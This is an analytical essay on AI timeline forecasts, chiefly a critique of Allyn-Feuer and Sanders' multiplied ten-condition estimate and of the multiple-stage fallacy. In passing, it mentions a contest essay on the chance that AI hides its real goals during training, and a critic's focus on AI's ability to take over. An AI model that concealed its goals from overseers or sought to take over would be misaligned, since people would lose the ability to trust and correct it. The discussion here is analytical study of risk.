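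The new figure changed the forecasts substantially. Simple extrapolations put SAR between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Another forecast used only the existing model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. That date deserves the least weight because it comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. If the model was wrong in a way that none of its settings can represent, those simulations may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

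Each author now thinks SAR is likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. TED-AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including AI research, so whoever gave 65 percent must expect TED-AI to follow SAR before 2028 in at least 65 percent of the cases where SAR arrives by then.

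Other people call these milestones superintelligence. According to the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article on the defence news site Defense One, experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses the word for both SAR and TED-AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but puts the chance of an SAR that year somewhat below 50 percent. Neither system is an ASI in the AI Futures Project's terms. An SAR only has to match the best researchers in one field, so "superintelligence in 2027" can mean something far short of Bostrom's definition.

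Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil by writing that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Those dates are 13 years apart, but they are for different targets. When both were asked how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert, Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent and Erdil about 20 percent. According to Patel, both thought this was not a huge difference. The "superintelligence" that Kokotajlo expects in 2027 is also more likely to be TED-AI than ASI. ASI before 2028 can't be more probable than TED-AI before 2028, and the November update gives no probability above 65 percent for the latter.

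METR's assessment bears most directly on SAR, because it concerns how much AI is already contributing to AI research. Using it to forecast when superintelligence will arrive also requires estimates for the steps from SAR to TED-AI and from TED-AI to ASI. For example, a forecaster might give SAR a 60 percent chance by the end of 2027, TED-AI a 70 percent chance of following within a year, and ASI a 50 percent chance of following within another year. The chance that all three arrive on that schedule, with superintelligence by the end of 2029, is then 21 percent.

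## The estimate that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely

Long chains of steps can also produce very low probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4 percent. They wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's prize contest, which asked how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10 and 45 percent, at least 25 times the paper's figure.

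In most of the earlier examples, someone forecast a weak system and then attributed to it the dangers of a stronger one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may instead have forecast something harder to build than what the judges had in mind.

Their paper was not among the six winners that Schukraft and the other judges chose from 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). This is only weak evidence about whether their 0.4 percent estimate is right. Schukraft remarked that other judges could reasonably have picked other winners, and one of the second prizes went to an essay that also estimated a probability below 1 percent, in its case the probability that AI would hide its real goals during training.

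### The contest's AGI and the paper's

The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can train "quickly and affordably" to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this *transformative AGI* and take it to mean AI that can do nearly all human tasks for $25 an hour or less, and in bulk. They stress that this is a much higher bar than massive progress in AI. A superhuman AGI that was expensive to run would not meet it, nor would a cheap one that was brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

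Transformative AGI differs from Karnofsky's transformative AI, which he defines roughly by how much AI changes society. Someone could therefore accept the 0.4 percent estimate for transformative AGI and still think transformative AI is likely by 2043. The contest made the two easy to confuse because its question was about "AGI", but Schukraft described its subject as the timeline to "transformative AI".

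One of the two differences between the paper's interpretation and the contest's wording is the paper's fixed price. An AI surgeon that cost $100 an hour would be cheaper than most human surgeons but would exceed the $25 limit. For low-paid work the fixed price is more lenient than the contest's wording, so the overall effect is unclear.

The paper's definition also differs from the contest's in requiring that AI be deployed in large quantities. If a company had only enough chips to replace a thousand workers at human cost, its system could meet the contest's definition but not the paper's. In the paper's defence, customers competing for scarce chips would drive up the price, and the system would soon cost more than people. But the contest's definition concerns what AI can be trained to do at human cost, and doesn't specify a quantity.

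### The ten conditions

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% | Contest's definition |
| 2. AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Contest's definition ("quickly") |
| 3. Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | Contest's definition |
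| 4. Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | Contest's definition (physical tasks); the numbers come from "in bulk" |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | The paper's "in bulk" |
| 6. Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% | Possible delay |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% | Possible delay |
| 8. Nor do wars | 70% | 0.47% | Possible delay |
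| 9. Nor do pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | Possible delay |
| 10. Nor do severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% | Possible delay |

The second condition is less obvious than the others, because computers already learn some things very fast. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, explained it in comments on the paper. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate the board and tell who won. Self-driving cars have to learn partly from real roads, and have taken far longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. An AI swimming instructor would be harder still to train. If AGI arrived in 2038, only a few years would remain before 2043 to teach it nearly every job.

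The third condition lowers the result most. It starts from an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> computer operations per second, and assumes that an early AGI could need anywhere from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. Critics thought the brain estimate was far too high. Self-driving cars use about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, but if driving takes even 1 percent of a brain, the paper's estimate implies that they should need at least 10<sup>18</sup>. Sanders called this an excellent argument but replied that the cars still performed badly in unfamiliar places and unusual situations. He also said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the condition's 16 percent probability. Even at 36 percent, the final result would be 0.9 percent.

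The first five conditions multiply to about 1.1 percent, and the five possible delays reduce that to 0.4 percent. The estimate would therefore be close to 1 percent even without wars, pandemics or regulation. The fifth condition comes from the paper's own phrase "in bulk", and removing it raises the full estimate from 0.4 to 0.87 percent. By this measure, using a stricter target than the contest's lowers the estimate by a factor of about two.

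Readers who want to know what will happen if nobody intervenes should also leave out the sixth condition, because it accounts for the chance that regulators will intervene.

The seventh condition causes a different problem for anyone interested in risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest, for example, that a superintelligent but expensive AGI could delay transformative AGI by warning people that going further could be disastrous for them and for itself. The paper would count that future as having no transformative AGI, even though superintelligence would exist by 2043.

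### What the low number leaves out

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that non-transformative AGI may well arrive by 2043. In a later comment, Sanders called the odds of AGI by then "much, much higher" than the odds of transformative AGI. He said they would have given a higher probability if the contest had been about AI as smart as humans, or AI that doubled the world's output. He also said he and Allyn-Feuer were very bullish on AI progress, and he considered AI safety important and neglected.

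The paper's table gives a rough idea of how much higher the probability of ordinary AGI would be. Keeping only the algorithms and the five possible delays gives 23 percent, and also requiring fast learning lowers that to 9 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because ordinary AGI could arrive years before transformative AGI, leaving less time for a war or a pandemic to delay it.

The difference matters when someone combines the paper's forecast with an estimate of danger. Suppose AGI of some kind has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2043 and transformative AGI has a 0.4 percent chance. Out of 100,000 possible futures, 40,000 have AGI, and 400 of those have transformative AGI. If catastrophe follows in 15 percent of the 400 and 5 percent of the other 39,600, there are 60 + 1,980 = 2,040 catastrophes, an overall risk of about 2 percent. Among the 40,000 futures with AGI, the risk is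 5.1 percent.

A reader who multiplies the paper's 0.4 percent by that 5.1 percent gets 0.02 percent, a hundredth of the correct answer. As in the earlier example with superintelligence, the product is the correct answer multiplied by the bridge probability, which here is the 1 in 100 chance that AGI becomes transformative by the deadline.

Using the 15 percent risk instead gives 0.06 percent. That is a valid estimate of the chance that transformative AGI arrives by 2043 and causes a catastrophe, but it leaves out 1,980 of the 2,040 catastrophes. Even if the risk from non-transformative AGI were only 1 percent, the total would be about 0.46 percent, nearly eight times as high.

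Whether AGI could be dangerous without being transformative depends on how the catastrophe happens. A government could afford $1,000 an hour for a superhuman AI hacker or weapons designer, and neither job needs a robot. One critic of the paper said people should watch for the ability to take over, which is a much lower bar than doing nearly every job cheaply. But some scenarios, in which AI systems outnumber human workers and gradually replace them, do require cheap AI in bulk.

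The dates don't match either, because the contest's question about risk assumed AGI by 2070, not 2043. The paper gives transformative AGI a 41 percent chance by 2100, and Sanders later guessed about 3 percent by 2053. A straight line between those two figures gives about 17 percent by 2070. Multiplied by a 15 percent risk, that comes to 2.5 percent, about forty times the result for 2043. The straight line is only a rough guide, because Sanders expects the chance to rise slowly, then faster, then slowly again. But the estimate of "less than 1 percent" by 2043 doesn't mean that the paper's authors thought the danger negligible for the rest of the century.

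### The multiple-stage fallacy

Most critics of the paper objected to its method, which they called an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky described this fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post. Someone who commits it divides an event into stages, gives each stage a probability, and multiplies the probabilities, ending up with a number that is far too small.

His example was Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Trump a 2 percent chance of winning it. Silver divided the race into six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, recounts that Silver's numbers then implied a 25 percent chance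 of surviving the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75 percent.

Yudkowsky concedes that a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015. He thinks Silver erred on the later stages, probably by picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates. A Trump who had survived four stages would be a much stronger candidate than Silver believed, and have a better chance in the fifth.

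This effect can be large. For example, a forecaster might think a candidate is 90 percent likely to be weak and 10 percent likely to be strong. A weak candidate has a 40 percent chance of surviving each of six stages, and a strong one has a 90 percent chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 45 percent, and multiplying that figure across all six stages gives a 0.8 percent chance of surviving them all. The correct figure is 5.7 percent, because each stage a candidate survives makes it more likely that the candidate is strong. A candidate who survives four stages is probably strong, and has a 77 percent chance of surviving the fifth. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this find it hard to adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

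People also overlook other routes to the same result. Arbital points out that Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth, so he didn't need to survive every stage to win.

The remaining problem is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Ten stages at 80 percent each give a combined probability of 11 percent, while ten at 95 percent give 60 percent. The markets' 75 percent for Trump implied something like 80 and 90 percent for the last two stages. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence would hesitate to assign probabilities that high, and he recommends never using the method.

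### Defences of multiplying

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages is mathematically sound. For any events A, B and C, the chance that all three happen is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). If the estimate is wrong, either some of the probabilities are wrong or transformative AGI by 2043 doesn't require all the stages.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defends the method on those grounds. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he knew of only one likely route from freezing to revival. He admitted that his original version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave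 a 75 percent chance of failure, a mistake he later corrected. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine a world in which several unlikely things have happened.

As evidence that the method works, Kaufman says that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many customers will get through each step before a purchase. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. These are reasons not to reject it outright, but a business can count how many customers leave at each step, and nobody has comparable data on AGI. Kaufman wanted to see many more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, and two disputed cases are too few to justify calling it one.

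The answers of Carlsmith's reviewers suggest that Yudkowsky's worry about conditioning is realistic. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of Carlsmith's six premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one. If the early premises come true, that is evidence for the reviewers who expected them to, who also tend to think the later premises likely. Someone who is unsure which reviewers to trust should therefore give the later premises a higher probability after assuming the earlier ones. The evidence is weak, since it comes from about a dozen people, and the calculation leaves out one of them and fills in some missing answers for another. It also doesn't show that any individual reviewer made a mistake.

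The opposite error can occur in arguments that an event is likely because it could happen in many ways. Ten independent routes to catastrophe give a total probability of 18 percent if each has a 2 percent chance, and 40 percent if each has a 5 percent chance. Few people can tell by intuition which of those chances is right for an unfamiliar scenario, so slightly overestimating each route's probability can make almost anything look probable. People who argue this way seldom give a number for each route, which makes the error harder to spot than in a table of ten probabilities.

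### Whether the paper commits it

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the fallacy and tried to avoid it by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions held. Without that assumption, they would have given the growth in chips and power a probability much lower than 46 percent.

They may still not have adjusted enough. The 70 percent for war depends heavily on the possibility that China will invade Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. But the fifth condition already assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, much of it probably outside Taiwan. Sanders accepted that they might have been thinking too much of where factories are today. Even so, raising the 70 percent to 90 would only increase the result from 0.4 to about 0.5 percent.

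Critics also argued that the conditions can compensate for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can work with a clumsier robot. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average only 1 time in 32, but their total may be above average half the time. A table that requires success on every line leaves out worlds in which excellent algorithms make up for slow chip production. The paper partly accounts for such worlds, because its estimates for cost and chips average over a wide range of possible computing needs.

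The table's most important omission is events that could bring transformative AGI forward, although it includes five kinds that could delay it. One critic suggested three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligent AGI, and an investment boom caused by rapid economic growth. If each had a 5 percent chance of making transformative AGI arrive by 2043 when it otherwise would not, the total probability would rise from 0.4 to about 14 percent. With a 1 percent chance each, it would be about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers. The 5 percent figures may be too high, because a world that was going to miss 2043 by decades would need an extraordinary boost.

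### Strict target or low probabilities

Definitional drift changes which event an argument is about, while the multiple-stage fallacy gives the wrong probability for the event, and an argument can have either problem without the other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders keep the same definition of transformative AGI through all ten conditions, so they don't multiply probabilities for different systems.

Good Judgment's superforecasters answered a very similar question at about the same time. In May 2023 they gave a 12 percent chance that by 2043 a computer program would be able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Their definition didn't require such AI to exist in large quantities. Without that requirement the paper's figure is 0.87 percent, still about fourteen times lower. Their definition also included AI that transformed the world as profoundly by other means, which explains some of the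 difference, but probably not most of it.

The rest must come from the probabilities and the structure of the table. Moving each of the ten probabilities halfway to 100 percent (60 becomes 80, 16 becomes 58, and so on) raises the product from 0.4 to 12 percent, the same as the superforecasters' figure. None of these changes would seem absurd on its own, except perhaps the one to the third condition. The product is so sensitive to these estimates that "less than 1 percent" conveys much more confidence than they can support.

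The strict definition of transformative AGI matters more when the estimate is compared with forecasts of ordinary AGI. It accounts for most of the difference between 0.4 percent and the 9 or 23 percent that the same table gives for less demanding systems. So someone who quotes the paper to show that AGI is very unlikely by 2043 is changing the definition, even though the paper keeps it fixed.

### The conditions in late 2026

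*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, looks back at the model behind Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. A 2023 revision that allowed for AI speeding up its own development moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and the post says even 2043 now feels "on the late side". But the post calls the target AGI, and neither "AGI" nor "transformative AI" refers to AI that can do nearly all physical work cheaply and in bulk.

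The paper's first condition now looks considerably more likely than 60 percent. AI can complete long programming tasks by itself and has produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. There is less evidence about learning. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can quickly work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, but a simulated puzzle gives feedback much faster than most jobs do. On cost, one critic noted in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for far less than a person paid $25 an hour. Running costs are therefore low for many tasks AI can do, but nobody knows what they will be for tasks it can't do yet.

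Robots may now be one of the main obstacles. Sanders observed in 2023 that many people around the world would gladly steer robots by remote control for a dollar an hour, yet companies weren't hiring them. If human intelligence couldn't make those robots useful, better AI alone wouldn't either. But one of the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 thought that including physical jobs delayed AGI by only one to three years.

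None of the five possible delays had stopped AI development by December 2026. If their risks are spread evenly up to 2043, the chance of avoiding all of them has risen from 38 to about 45 percent because less time is left.

The total rises to about 5 percent, more than ten times the original estimate, if we use 95 percent for algorithms, 80 percent for learning, 50 percent for cost and the 45 percent for delays, and keep the paper's figures for robots and chips. The first three numbers are only illustrative.

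It is harder to judge how much faster progress will become. Sanders argued that if AI research depends equally on labour and capital, making the labour four times as productive might not be path-breaking, because researchers would still be short of computing power for experiments. In a standard economic model with those equal shares, output would only double. That is close to the estimate that AI already makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If everything moved 1.7 times as fast, the 16 years from 2027 to 2043 would yield roughly 27 years of progress, reaching about the point that Sanders had expected in 2054, just after the year for which he guessed 3 percent. This calculation overstates progress in robots and chip factories, which faster AI research doesn't directly build, but it is too cautious if AI research keeps accelerating, as the AI Futures Project expects.

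If only office work counts, the calculation no longer includes the need for robots or chips in bulk, and the illustrative numbers give a 17 percent chance by 2043. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's dates imply about 27 percent for a similar target, though the panel allows AI to cost five times as much as a person.
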